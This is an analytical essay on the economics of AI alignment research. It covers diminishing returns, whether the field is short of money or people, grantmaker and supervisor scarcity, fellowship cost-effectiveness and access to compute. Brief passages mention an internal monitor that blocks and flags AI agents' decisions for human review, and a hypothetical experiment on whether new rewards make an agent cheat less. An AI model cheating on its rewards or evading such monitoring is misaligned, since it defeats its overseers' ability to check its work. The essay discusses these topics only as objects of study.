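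The chance that the next person-year solves the problem is about 0.22 percent after 100 failed person-years and 0.043 percent after 1,000. It falls by a factor of five rather than ten because the failures have ruled out the easier possibilities. After about 3,700 person-years the chance starts to rise again, but only because the model guarantees a solution by 10,000. If we start with a 50 percent chance that no amount of work will solve the problem, the figure after 1,000 failed person-years is 0.011 percent, a quarter as much.

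Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to a field with many problems. A field might have 30 equally valuable problems: ten that take one person-year each, ten that take 10 and ten that take 100. If researchers start with the easiest, the first ten solutions take 10 person-years in total, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000. Each group is worth the same but takes ten times as much work as the one before, so returns are roughly logarithmic in hindsight as well as in expectation.

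The order in which people tackle problems only modestly changes how fast returns fall. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, researchers divide their effort equally among 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the last. If returns were logarithmic, the marginal return would halve between 1,000 and 2,000 units of effort. Here it falls only by a factor of 1.4, because fewer problems remain and each gets more attention. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9. Cotton-Barratt doubts that the difference matters much in practice, since real fields usually find new questions as they grow.

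### Where the logarithmic argument fails

The argument can fail when we know more about the problem. If a solution includes a routine part that costs $100 million, doubling a budget of $1 million achieves almost nothing, and much of the benefit comes just after the budget passes $100 million. If developers knew they could make a system safe with 100,000 hours of manual checking, research on shortcuts might have logarithmic returns up to that point, but the chance of success would jump once they had paid for all the hours.

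Returns can also be close to linear. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of paying people to haul away a pile of trash, where twice the money removes about twice as much. Similarly, running an established safety test on 20 new models takes roughly twice as much work as running it on 10.

The argument applies to a whole field only if hard problems are not systematically more valuable than easy ones and no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. Alignment may violate both conditions. If the most important question is also the hardest, starting with the easy ones gives poor returns early and a large gain at the end. Cotton-Barratt notes that one sub-question may account for nearly all of a problem's difficulty. If nine parts of a problem take a year each and the tenth takes 1,000 years, a field that has solved the first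 nine has done less than 1 percent of the work.

The single-problem model also assumes that people can recognise success. That is easy with a mathematical proof, but a lab could decide that an alignment method works, stop funding research on it, and discover the remaining problem only in a more capable model. The logarithmic curve is still a reasonable default when a funder knows very little, though it reflects that lack of knowledge more than the nature of alignment research.

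### Are returns still rising in alignment?

A very small field can have increasing returns, because everyone benefits from the same tools, mentors and well-defined problems. Suppose a field needs 5 people to maintain its shared software and tests. With 10 staff, it has 5 left for research. With 20, it has 15, so doubling the staff triples the number doing research. In a field of 600, however, doubling the staff raises that number from 595 to 1,195, which is hardly more than double.

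Technical AI safety as a whole has probably passed this stage for basic tools, but some parts of it may not have. AI control, for example, accounts for far fewer conference papers than interpretability, though much control research may appear elsewhere. A second or third group working on a neglected question may make the first more productive, because the groups can check each other's results, train newcomers and agree on what would count as a solution.

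New AI models can also create new easy problems. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) describes AI research in which each generation of AI agents quickly makes the advances it can, then runs into diminishing returns until a better generation arrives. Similarly, when models began to write out their reasoning, alignment researchers could run many cheap experiments on whether that reasoning was honest. If new models keep creating such opportunities, output per researcher might stay high for years. But that output may not amount to progress, because the same models may also have created the problems that researchers are solving.

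### Tractable questions and rare insights

Returns could also be low from the start. A newcomer who needs a paper within a year has good reason to choose a question with an available dataset and a clear metric, even if another question matters more. Suppose 300 of a field's 600 researchers work on the most important questions. If the field doubles but only one newcomer in ten joins them, the number working on those questions rises by only 20 percent, to 360.

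Some indirect evidence supports this worry. Most of the recent growth in safety papers came from outside the dedicated field, where authors presumably face the usual academic pressure to publish. Chu and Evans also offer a reason why researchers in crowded fields would stay close to well-known work. But none of this shows that these researchers choose unimportant questions. Work on tractable questions sometimes produces tools that make harder ones approachable, and people with different ideals of alignment would disagree about which questions are important. A funder could investigate by asking experts to rate the importance of the questions in old and new papers without telling them the dates.

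If the hard parts of alignment need a rare insight, the return from each added researcher may be low but fall little as the field grows. Suppose each researcher has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having the crucial idea in a given year. A field of 600 then has a 5.8 percent chance of finding it that year, and a field of 1,200 has almost double that, 11.3 percent. This assumes that newcomers are as likely to have the idea as the people already there. Newcomers will add less if the most suitable people joined early, but outsiders could add more if the field has mostly attracted people with similar training.

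These possibilities make it hard to defend a single elasticity for alignment. In large areas with established methods, such as interpretability, doubling the number of researchers probably yields noticeably less than double the results. When only one group is working on a neglected question, there is little reason to expect a second group to achieve less than the first, and it may well achieve more.

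## Is alignment research short of money or of people?

A field is short of money when funders run out of it and have to turn down projects they would like to support. It is short of people when organisations have the money for a post but can't fill it. Both can happen in the same year, since alignment has several funders and many kinds of job.

Either shortage is hard to observe from outside, because funders decide which projects are good enough to fund and employers decide which applicants are good enough to hire. A stricter test is how much money an organisation would give up to get one more suitable person. If a research lead costs $500,000 a year and a nonprofit would give up $2 million of funding to get one, money isn't its main problem. The actual evidence is looser and consists mostly of funders, employers and training programmes describing their own needs, often while recruiting or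 raising money.

### How the diagnosis changed

For several years before 2023, grantmakers generally had more money than alignment projects they wanted to fund. Alignment researcher John Wentworth reported in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023) that this had reversed within a month or two. He had heard that one funding round drew far more promising applications than it could pay for, and that the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants, also couldn't afford everything it wanted to support. He made clear that he was passing on casual conversations.

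One commenter blamed the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had given away a lot of money without being very selective. Its grants had drawn new people into the field, and those people were still looking for funding after the exchange failed.

Small projects probably suffered most. According to another commenter's figures for 2022, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made 53 AI safety grants averaging $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135 averaging $38,000. Assessing a small grant can take nearly as much work as assessing a large one, so an individual who wanted $10,000 might have had more trouble getting it than an organisation that wanted $1 million. Commenters disagreed about whether Open Philanthropy itself was short of money. Its staff had told one commenter that it had too few grantmakers, but it had also raised its bar for grants after FTX failed,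 as a funder short of money would.

The gaps were still there in late 2024. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, Benjamin Todd (2024) pointed out that Open Philanthropy could easily miss individuals, new organisations that needed less than $250,000, and anyone who needed a quick answer.

A year later, Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team had tripled its staff and was making about three times as many grants. Jake Mendel (2025) reported in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* that the team's annual grant total had grown from $40 million to over $140 million, and that the team thought its impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If so, good grants grew roughly in proportion to the number of grantmakers (an elasticity of about one), and the funder was far from running out of worthwhile projects. But the team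 was judging its own grants, and many of the projects had not had time to produce results.

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving wrote that the field had more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff time was the main limit on its impact. A few months earlier, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026), a managing director there, wrote that he expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, money that would otherwise usually sit in an account for another year.

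The blogger Scott Alexander, who sometimes works as a temporary grantmaker for another fund, found this hard to believe. He could immediately name five organisations that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use. Muehlhauser gave several reasons why good organisations might still want money. Some want money from other sources so that they don't depend on one donor. Others could do useful work with more money, but not useful enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. Still others are waiting because there are too few grantmakers to reassess them sooner.

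The need for money from independent funders seems substantial. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, Coefficient Giving calls total spending in the field too low and says it can typically point outside donors to grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as its own marginal grants. A new donor's dollar can therefore be worth several of Coefficient Giving's, even while some of Coefficient Giving's money remains unspent.

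### What the Alignment Project's award rate shows

The first round of the Alignment Project, the British government's grant fund, looks like evidence that money is scarce. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, about 7 percent of all those it received. With £27 million in total, the average is £450,000 per project.

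A low award rate doesn't by itself prove a shortage of money, because the number of applications depends on how easy it is to apply. Suppose there are 60 good projects and a fund can pay for exactly 60. It funds 7.5 percent of applications if it gets 800, but only 0.75 percent if a shorter form and AI writing tools raise the number to 8,000. Every good project gets funded in both cases. A high award rate can also mislead, if researchers with good ideas don't apply because they have heard that the fund is nearly empty.

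The stage at which AISI rejected applicants is more informative. About 700 proposals failed the first screening, which covered relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. Of the 101 applicants who wrote full proposals, 59 percent got money. Funding the other 41 applicants at the average grant size would have cost about £18 million. That is the largest the funding shortage among full proposals could have been, and it assumes all 41 proposals were good. But AISI may have kept the shortlist short to fit its rough budget, in which case some of the 700 were also rejected for lack of money.

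The fund's growth is better evidence that money was a limit. It launched in July 2025 with a little over £15 million, and new partners and other additions brought in another £12 million before the awards. At £450,000 each, £15 million pays for 33 projects. If AISI would otherwise have stopped there, the other 27 projects depended on the new money, and its reviewers evidently thought them worth funding. AISI could measure the shortage directly by publishing the scores of rejected proposals and checking later which ones went ahead with other funding.

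AISI planned to open a second round in summer 2026, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme this year as unlikely. The institute does expect to offer other academic grants.

### Many graduates, few supervisors

The supply of beginners looks very large. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published evidence on hiring, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, and between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows will finish such programmes this year. Many programmes leave places unfilled. Yet organisations keep reporting that they can't find the people they need.

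The number of fellows is hard to reconcile with the size of the field. According to the most detailed count, the field had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, including those in policy. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay studied 647 profiles of alumni from nine fellowships and judged that about 80 percent were still working in AI safety. If 80 percent of this year's fellows also stayed, they would add at least 1,600 people and more than double the field in a year.

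Some of these numbers must be misleading. The headcount probably misses many people, and some fellows appear more than once, since 11 percent of Clay's alumni went on to another fellowship. Clay judged quickly who counted as working in AI safety, without a formal definition, and covered only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, which those who have left the field may be less likely to do. The newer, shorter and remote programmes may place far fewer of their graduates.

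John Teichman of MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, offers an explanation for the hiring problem, based on interviews with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Many organisations had too few senior people to supervise juniors, which held them back even when they had funding. They therefore hired only people who could choose their own research questions and work almost alone.

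Senior and junior researchers are complements in research production. Suppose each senior can supervise three juniors, and one junior in six becomes a senior each year. Even if nobody leaves, the number of seniors can grow by at most 3 × 1/6, or 50 percent, a year. If juniors take twice as long to develop, the limit is 25 percent. Budgets can grow much faster. To keep up, the field would have to bring in seniors from elsewhere or have each senior supervise more people, and Teichman's interviewees thought that quality suffers when seniors take on too many.

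Admissions data from MATS complicate this account. Ryan Kidd of MATS reports in *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* that the acceptance rate for fellows fell from 33 percent in summer 2022 to 4.3 percent in summer 2025. But the acceptance rate for mentors also fell, from 100 percent to 27 percent for the winter 2026 programme. MATS now turns away almost three-quarters of the people who offer to mentor, which doesn't look like a shortage of mentors. Perhaps many of them are too junior. Mentoring someone for 12 weeks with help from a MATS research manager is also a much smaller commitment than supervising an employee for years.

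Employers also have trouble telling which graduates are good. Teichman's interviewees gave little weight to professors' references and a lot to the opinion of a trusted colleague who had worked with the candidate. Some wanted four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many candidates as a three-month fellowship but produce less research. These trials would be a fairly cheap way to find people the field currently overlooks.

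This makes it hard to say how much a fellowship adds. In a 2025 survey by MATS, 32 alumni credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger CV may only help one applicant get a job that another would have done equally well. It still has some value if it helps an employer avoid a bad hire. More engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond to the survey.

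### Managers and founders

Demand for staff varies a lot between jobs. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (Kidd, 2024) summarises 31 interviews with senior people in the field and sorts the staff that organisations wanted into three types. Connectors start new lines of research, Iterators run experiments within existing ones, and Amplifiers manage people and projects. MATS found that frontier labs' safety teams and organisations with fewer than ten staff most wanted Iterators, while those with 10 to 30 most wanted Amplifiers. The demand for Amplifiers makes sense, since an organisation of 20 is usually too big for its founder to supervise everyone.

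Teichman still found a strong preference for Iterators in late 2025. But most of the technical organisations he interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more routine experiments. A fellowship that trains people for today's vacancies might therefore leave the field with the wrong mix of researchers by the time its trainees are ready to lead.

Management may be the easiest of these shortages to fix. Kidd told the podcast *Into AI Safety* that Amplifiers offered the easiest gains in field-building. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists research managers among the hardest people to find, although a good one need not be a great researcher. Senior operations staff are scarce as well. Openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, but employers want someone who has run a growing organisation and also understands AI safety, and most of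 the people they meet have only one of these qualifications. Without a good head of operations, an organisation may be unable to hire several researchers it could otherwise afford.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid evidence for or against the common claim that founders are scarce. Nobody seems to publish how many alignment organisations start each year or how many survive. One might expect a shortage because running an organisation is risky and often pays no better than research, and because most people enter the field through programmes that select for research skill. On the other hand, about 10 percent of the 446 MATS alumni had co-founded an AI safety startup.

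Funders can also easily count a successful founder twice. Timaeus, a research group that later merged into Resolution, got its first $143,000 through Manifund, a platform that gives individuals budgets to award as grants. Manifund now values that stake at $7.6 million, based on Resolution's $160 million grant, and considers this enough to cover the cost of its whole programme so far. But *MATS alumni impact analysis*, a survey of former fellows, includes a response crediting MATS with speeding up Timaeus's research by more than a year. If Manifund and MATS each claim the full value of Timaeus, they will overstate what their money achieved. The $7.6 million is also based on what a later funder was willing to spend, and does not yet measure research results.

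### Are there really too few grantmakers?

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. Marcus Abramovitch, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, was not convinced that this was too few. He guessed that the field had about 1,400 workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. Many of those workers have jobs at companies or in government and need no grants, and renewing a grant to a well-known organisation should not take long.

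Mendel, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, replied that the better comparison is with the people who could be working on AI safety if someone funded them. Much of grantmaking now is finding a gap, designing a project to fill it and persuading someone to run it, which takes far more time per dollar than judging applications. In one example Mendel gives, a researcher named Jason Gross asked for $10,000 of compute, and after several conversations Mendel gave him and a colleague $1 million to attempt something bigger. They later founded Theorem, a company that works on checking software mathematically.

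Another commenter, Aaron Scher, thought the whole case for more grantmakers depends on how well this active approach works. If there is lots of money and few strong applicants, grantmakers could leave and do research themselves. Scher wanted much more evidence. The published evidence is mostly success stories chosen by people who do this work. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* also recommends the job and reports that several funders are short of staff, but Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder.

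Some job applicants questioned whether talent was short at all. Coefficient Giving received over 1,500 applications in 2026 for a hiring round that included these roles, yet Muehlhauser says it routinely hires fewer people than planned because too few candidates clear its bar. One commenter concluded that an employer isn't short of talent if it leaves a supposedly critical post empty while qualified people apply. The number of applicants doesn't settle the matter, since it is no better as evidence than the number of grant applications. But the drawback of a high bar is unusually clear here. If an empty post delays $30 million of grants by a year, hiring even a mediocre grantmaker would be better than leaving it empty, unless they chose grants very badly.

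Muehlhauser replies that managers' time is scarce too. Mendel worries that seriously lowering the bar could cause slow, diffuse harm, though he admits that the team may have the balance wrong. Muehlhauser also says that some of his team's successful grantmakers came straight from university, so the job doesn't always require years of experience.

Lowering the bar for grants risks funding useless work. Commenters on Wentworth's post debated what would happen if a government gave alignment $100 billion. One expected useless projects with an alignment label to make up over 90 percent of the field, and the people running them to then set its standards and advise on the next grants. Another had argued that large, inefficient systems still achieve a lot, and that 300 perfectly coordinated people would produce far fewer results on cancer than the present system does. But cancer researchers can use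 clinical trials to find out what works. Alignment has no equally good test, so a funder that spends faster than it can judge may not notice when the quality falls. At current budgets, this is a reason for care with unfamiliar applicants, but little reason to delay money to groups whose work the funder already knows.

### How money creates talent

A shortage of people is partly the result of too little spending in earlier years. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and expand, so it values money they receive today more than money they receive in two years. How quickly funding adds people depends on where those people come from.

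Training beginners is the cheapest way, per person, to add researchers. The summer 2026 MATS programme lasted 12 weeks and gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for compute, housing, meals, travel and a research manager. From the autumn, MATS offers a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for compute, and it is moving to three cohorts a year. Pivotal Research runs a nine-week fellowship in London with a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000. It offers up to six more months of support for strong projects and accepted about 90 percent of extensions in its last cohort, so fellows don't seem to run short of money soon afterwards. The main delay comes later, because a fellow may need years of experience before they can supervise others.

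Higher pay can bring in researchers within months, because it attracts people who are already trained. But it can cost much more than the new hire's salary. A nonprofit with ten research leads on $300,000 each might have to offer $400,000 to get an eleventh. If, to be fair, it also has to raise the other ten to $400,000, the hire costs $1.4 million a year. A director who says the organisation has plenty of money but can't find people could then be right, and so could an economist who replies that it isn't paying enough. If many organisations raise salaries at once, pay rises across the field, as it did for American scientists.

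Frontier labs are the most obvious source of experienced staff. Coefficient Giving thinks many lab staff could have more impact by starting their own projects, and in September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind to find and fund such founders. 80,000 Hours describes two researchers who were leaving a major lab and had other job offers. Quick seed funding from Coefficient Giving let them start an organisation, and the grantmaker Catherine Brewer thinks the funder would probably have lost them if it had decided more slowly. The field gains less when a founder comes from a lab's alignment team rather than a capability team, though their independent work might still be worth more, for instance if the lab would not have published it.

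Some fellowship alumni also work at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Clay estimated their share at about 4.5 percent of the alumni in his data. Some of them may be doing capability research with skills that a safety donor paid for. He had no data on what the alumni would have done without a fellowship, so the programmes' overall effect could have been to move people into safety work or out of it.

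Scientists from other fields can bring seniority that fellowships can't supply. The Alignment Project's grantees include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and information shape behaviour, and Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, who are trying to make the results of AI training more predictable. They can all already lead a project and supervise students. They may know little about alignment at first, and AISI offers grantees an alignment researcher to discuss ideas with, which uses some of the same senior researchers' scarce time.

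Experienced professionals from outside research are also interested in joining the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 who were seriously trying to enter it. Most of the fellowships available to apply for select for research skills, so they don't suit the managers and operations staff that organisations say they lack.

### The price of a research year

A funder needs a common unit to compare ways of spending money on talent. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published models that use the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work is on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them.

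*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) calculates the QARYs from each participant as:

s × a × ∫ (h × r × p × d × k) dt, over the next 60 years

Here s is the weight for the type of researcher the participant becomes, and a is their ability relative to the average. The other variables can change from year to year: h is the time spent on research, r the relevance of the topic, p productivity relative to the person's peak, d the discount for later research, and k the chance of still working in AI. A programme's benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

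The simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist and, if so, would work from year 2 to year 60 at average ability. Without the programme, they would all choose topics irrelevant to safety. The expected gain is therefore 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student and 11.6 for all ten, or 58 per $1 million.

In this version, research done in 50 years is worth as much as research done today. The full model reduces the value of research by 20 percent for each year of delay. That discount alone lowers the programme's score from 58 to 2.9 QARYs per $1 million. The argument for such a steep discount is that research topics often grow exponentially at first, so early researchers have an outsized influence. According to the same analysis, a 30 percent rate is also plausible. Someone who thinks the best safety research will require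 more advanced models might prefer a negative rate, which would make later work worth more.

With all the adjustments, the model gives these results:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (for high-school students) | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
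| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Talented PhD student, five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Talented research scientist, one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The model assumes that the scientist is ten times as able as average and works on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. On those assumptions, one year of the scientist's time is worth 100 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), or 84 after small deductions for time and productivity. The model also assumes that the scientist would have done no safety-relevant work without the grant. If the scientist would have spent half the year on the same topic anyway, the benefit would be 42 QARYs.

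The result is most sensitive to the assumed relevance of the research topic. Researchers disagree about which topics matter, and plausible views can change the result by a factor of a thousand. The discount rate also has a huge effect on the totals. Undergraduate stipends score 18,000 QARYs per $1 million before the model adjusts for the discount rate, productivity and people leaving AI, and 340 afterwards. The discount rate has less effect on the ranking of student programmes, because most of them produce researchers at about the same time, but it matters a great deal when choosing between students and established scientists. Research that starts in eight years keeps 17 percent of its value at a discount rate of 20 percent a year, and only 6 percent at 30 percent.

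More ordinary assumptions, such as overheads, staff costs and students' job prospects, rarely changed a score by more than a factor of three. The weights for types of researcher are more questionable. A professor counts as ten scientists and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of a scientist, so one professor counts as much as 100 engineers. These weights are first guesses, adjusted to be consistent with one another, and they fit poorly with the interviews in which small organisations asked MATS for machine learning engineers.

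The model is also a poor guide to the situation in 2026, because it gives each student a fixed chance of becoming a researcher regardless of how many others are trying. If 2,000 fellows compete for 500 posts with adequate supervision, training another fellow mostly changes who gets a post, and the field gains only the difference in quality between that person and the one they displaced. Finding one more supervisor, who could take on three of the fellows who missed out, would add four people to the field. The high weight on professors may capture some of this benefit, but the model has no weight for research managers.

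## How much do compute and access to frontier models matter?

Even a researcher with good supervision needs models to study and computers to run them on. Money buys compute, because cloud companies rent chips to anyone who can pay, but it may not buy access to frontier models. Frontier labs control their unreleased models, their training data, the logs of what AI agents do inside the company, and the weights of their closed models (the numbers learned in training). A lab can refuse to share any of these at any price.

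Researchers outside the frontier labs have plenty of compute to rent. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. But Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding quickly, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30 percent from the start of 2026 to May.

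Nonprofits can't come close to matching the labs' compute. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while its capacity grew from the equivalent of 400,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, to 1.7 million. If it had about a million on average, each cost roughly $16,000 for the year. At that price, the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 would rent about 60,000 chips for a year if none of it went to salaries. That is less than 4 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

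### What each kind of research needs

| Kind of work | Compute | Access | Can money alone supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Almost none | Published work | Yes |
| Experiments on small open models | Modest | Public weights | Yes |
| Tests of released frontier models | Modest to large | The lab's public service | Mostly |
| Interpretability | Modest to large | Weights | Only for open models |
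| Training studies on frontier models | Very large | Weights, training data and methods | No |
| Studies of agents at work inside a lab | Small | Internal logs, often unreleased models | No |

Theorists mainly need time and colleagues. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* lists complexity theory, game theory and cryptography among the subjects the Alignment Project covers. A mathematician can work on any of these without a lab's permission.

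Experiments on open models cost more, but a grant can cover them. For example, training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples sometimes makes it misbehave on unrelated tasks. To find out when this happens, a researcher might train 50 copies of a small model on slightly different data and compare them. At MATS, the compute budget for a fellow, even a beginner, is now larger than the stipend.

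Interpretability researchers have to read a model's internal activity, which labs don't normally reveal to customers. They can read it in any open model they have the chips to run, but however much money they have, they can't read it in a closed model unless the lab grants them access.

Training studies on frontier models require a lot of compute and extensive access to the models. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new way of rewarding an agent makes it cheat less. The cleanest test is to train two copies of the same model, one with the old rewards and one with the new. Only the lab that built the model has the model, the training tasks and enough chips, and it can't use the chips training the second copy for products or capability research at the same time.

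Studying agents at work inside a lab takes little compute but a lot of trust. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions its agents made in August 2026. A real-time monitor had blocked more than 20,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and Anthropic sends the 50 or so most urgent to human reviewers. An outside team could learn a lot by checking a random sample of the rest for problems the system had ranked too low. The team would need only a few people and a modest computer, but it would also need Anthropic's consent.

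### How much compute do labs give to safety?

The most specific public figure for safety's share of compute comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Between 13 and 20 July 2026, about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research. For research and development carried out by AI itself, the share was about 12 percent. Anthropic presents these figures as a snapshot and expects them to change if labs coordinate to slow down.

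Anthropic considers the 6 percent figure conservative. According to IT之家, it leaves out work that improves both safety and capability, and the compute that runs safety classifiers. Gan points out that the figure also depends on staff's best-effort labels of their own work for that single week. Nobody has published a comparable figure for Anthropic from a year earlier, so we can't tell whether the share is rising.

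Six percent of Anthropic's research compute is still a lot of money. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier. If half of that went to research, 6 percent of the research half would be about $170 million a quarter, or nearly $700 million a year. Even without salaries, that would be about two-thirds of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026.

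A low share of compute doesn't prove that a lab neglects safety, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. If a lab had equal numbers of safety and capability researchers, but each capability researcher used 16 times as much compute as each safety researcher, safety's share would be about 6 percent. To estimate the marginal return on compute for safety research, we would need to know how many worthwhile safety experiments the lab delayed or dropped for lack of compute.

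In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed a much larger share, calling for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That target applies to budgets, not just compute, and covers a wider range of work, so a lab could be closer to it than its compute share suggests.

### Counting safety compute

Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic chose to measure compute partly because it is easier to verify than most research inputs. Chips are large, expensive and easy to count. It is harder to check what researchers use them for, and Anthropic plans and assesses its compute as one pool rather than by individual workload.

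In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that labs log how many chip-hours each workload used, who ran it and what it was for, and publish the totals. They think this basic system would be too easy to cheat if the results were used to enforce a slowdown, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a lab's total compute, the error could be larger than the safety share that Anthropic reported.

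Defining the categories is also difficult. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capability research than let real capability research escape a limit. They also treat work that uses little compute as negligible. Both choices make sense for slowing AI development, but they would produce poor statistics on alignment, because a theory team would hardly appear and some safety work that also advances capabilities would count as capability research. A limit on capability compute would also give labs a reason to relabel capability work as safety work, so a rise in the reported safety share after the limit took effect wouldn't necessarily mean more safety research.

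### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged to dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after it was formed. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never came close to receiving the 20 percent and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

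Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the promised compute would soon have become a small share of its total. The pledge covered compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of that year. A fifth of that is 20,000 chips, or about 1 percent of the 1.7 million that OpenAI had two years later. The pledge could also have meant a fifth of one year's use of those chips spread over four years, which would be only 5,000 chips at a time. But "secured" might have included chips ordered but not yet received, which would make the promise larger.

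A more useful pledge would commit a set share of each year's compute and define what counts as alignment research. The industry has not moved in that direction. Gan notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, sets no amount of compute for safety research.

### Can researchers make up for missing compute?

A funder who can't afford more chips might hire more researchers to design better experiments. How well that works depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. Of the two Whitfill and Wu estimates mentioned earlier, 2.58 suggests that researchers can readily substitute for compute, while the other, effectively zero, suggests that they can't.

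Both estimates use the same data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu assumed that labs keep their research costs as low as possible, and looked at how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly research compute per employee (K/L) responds to the wage relative to the price of a unit of compute (w/r). If σ is 2.58, a tenfold rise in the relative wage raises compute per employee about 380-fold, while if σ is zero, compute per employee doesn't change. The estimate of 2.58 is high because chips became much cheaper relative to staff and the labs bought far more compute per employee.

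The second version counts experiments near the scale of the newest models instead of raw compute. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but the newest model takes 1,000 times as much of it to train, a full-scale experiment costs 100 times as much as before. As computation got cheaper and training runs grew, the labs spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. When the input is raw compute, this looks like a shift toward something that had become cheaper, so researchers and compute look like substitutes. When the input is full-scale experiments, the labs were spending a larger share on something that had become more expensive, presumably because researchers couldn't replace it, which makes the two inputs look like complements.

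Statistical noise alone doesn't explain the disagreement. With the larger of the standard errors that Whitfill and Wu report, the 95 percent interval for the first estimate runs from about 1.3 to 3.9. The interval for the second ends at about 0.7, so the two estimates fall fairly clearly on opposite sides of 1.

Neither version is convincing. If the first were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result, but the result changed completely. The second depends on an assumption about research compute because there is no public record of it. A press report put OpenAI's research compute at a third of its training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every lab in every year. This assumes that the number of full-scale experiments each lab could run stayed constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a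 result.

The ratio is doubtful too. Josh You of Epoch AI later concluded that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. An error in the ratio would matter little if the ratio were off by the same factor every year, but nobody knows whether it was. The headcounts also include sales and operations staff, whose share of the workforce may have changed as the labs began selling products.

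Other models mostly assume a value for σ. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) uses a σ of 1 and tests how much that choice matters. It notes that if scientists are harder to replace than this implies, the best plan might be to spend more on them, since compute will grow faster than the number of scientists. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that experimental compute could be a bottleneck but leaves its full role to later research.

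The most recent attempt to separate the two inputs concerns Anthropic. The evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that AI itself caused 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research and development. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is below half, because the company would also have had a strong reason to buy more compute for its more productive researchers. One model he uses makes software progress proportional to:

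labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

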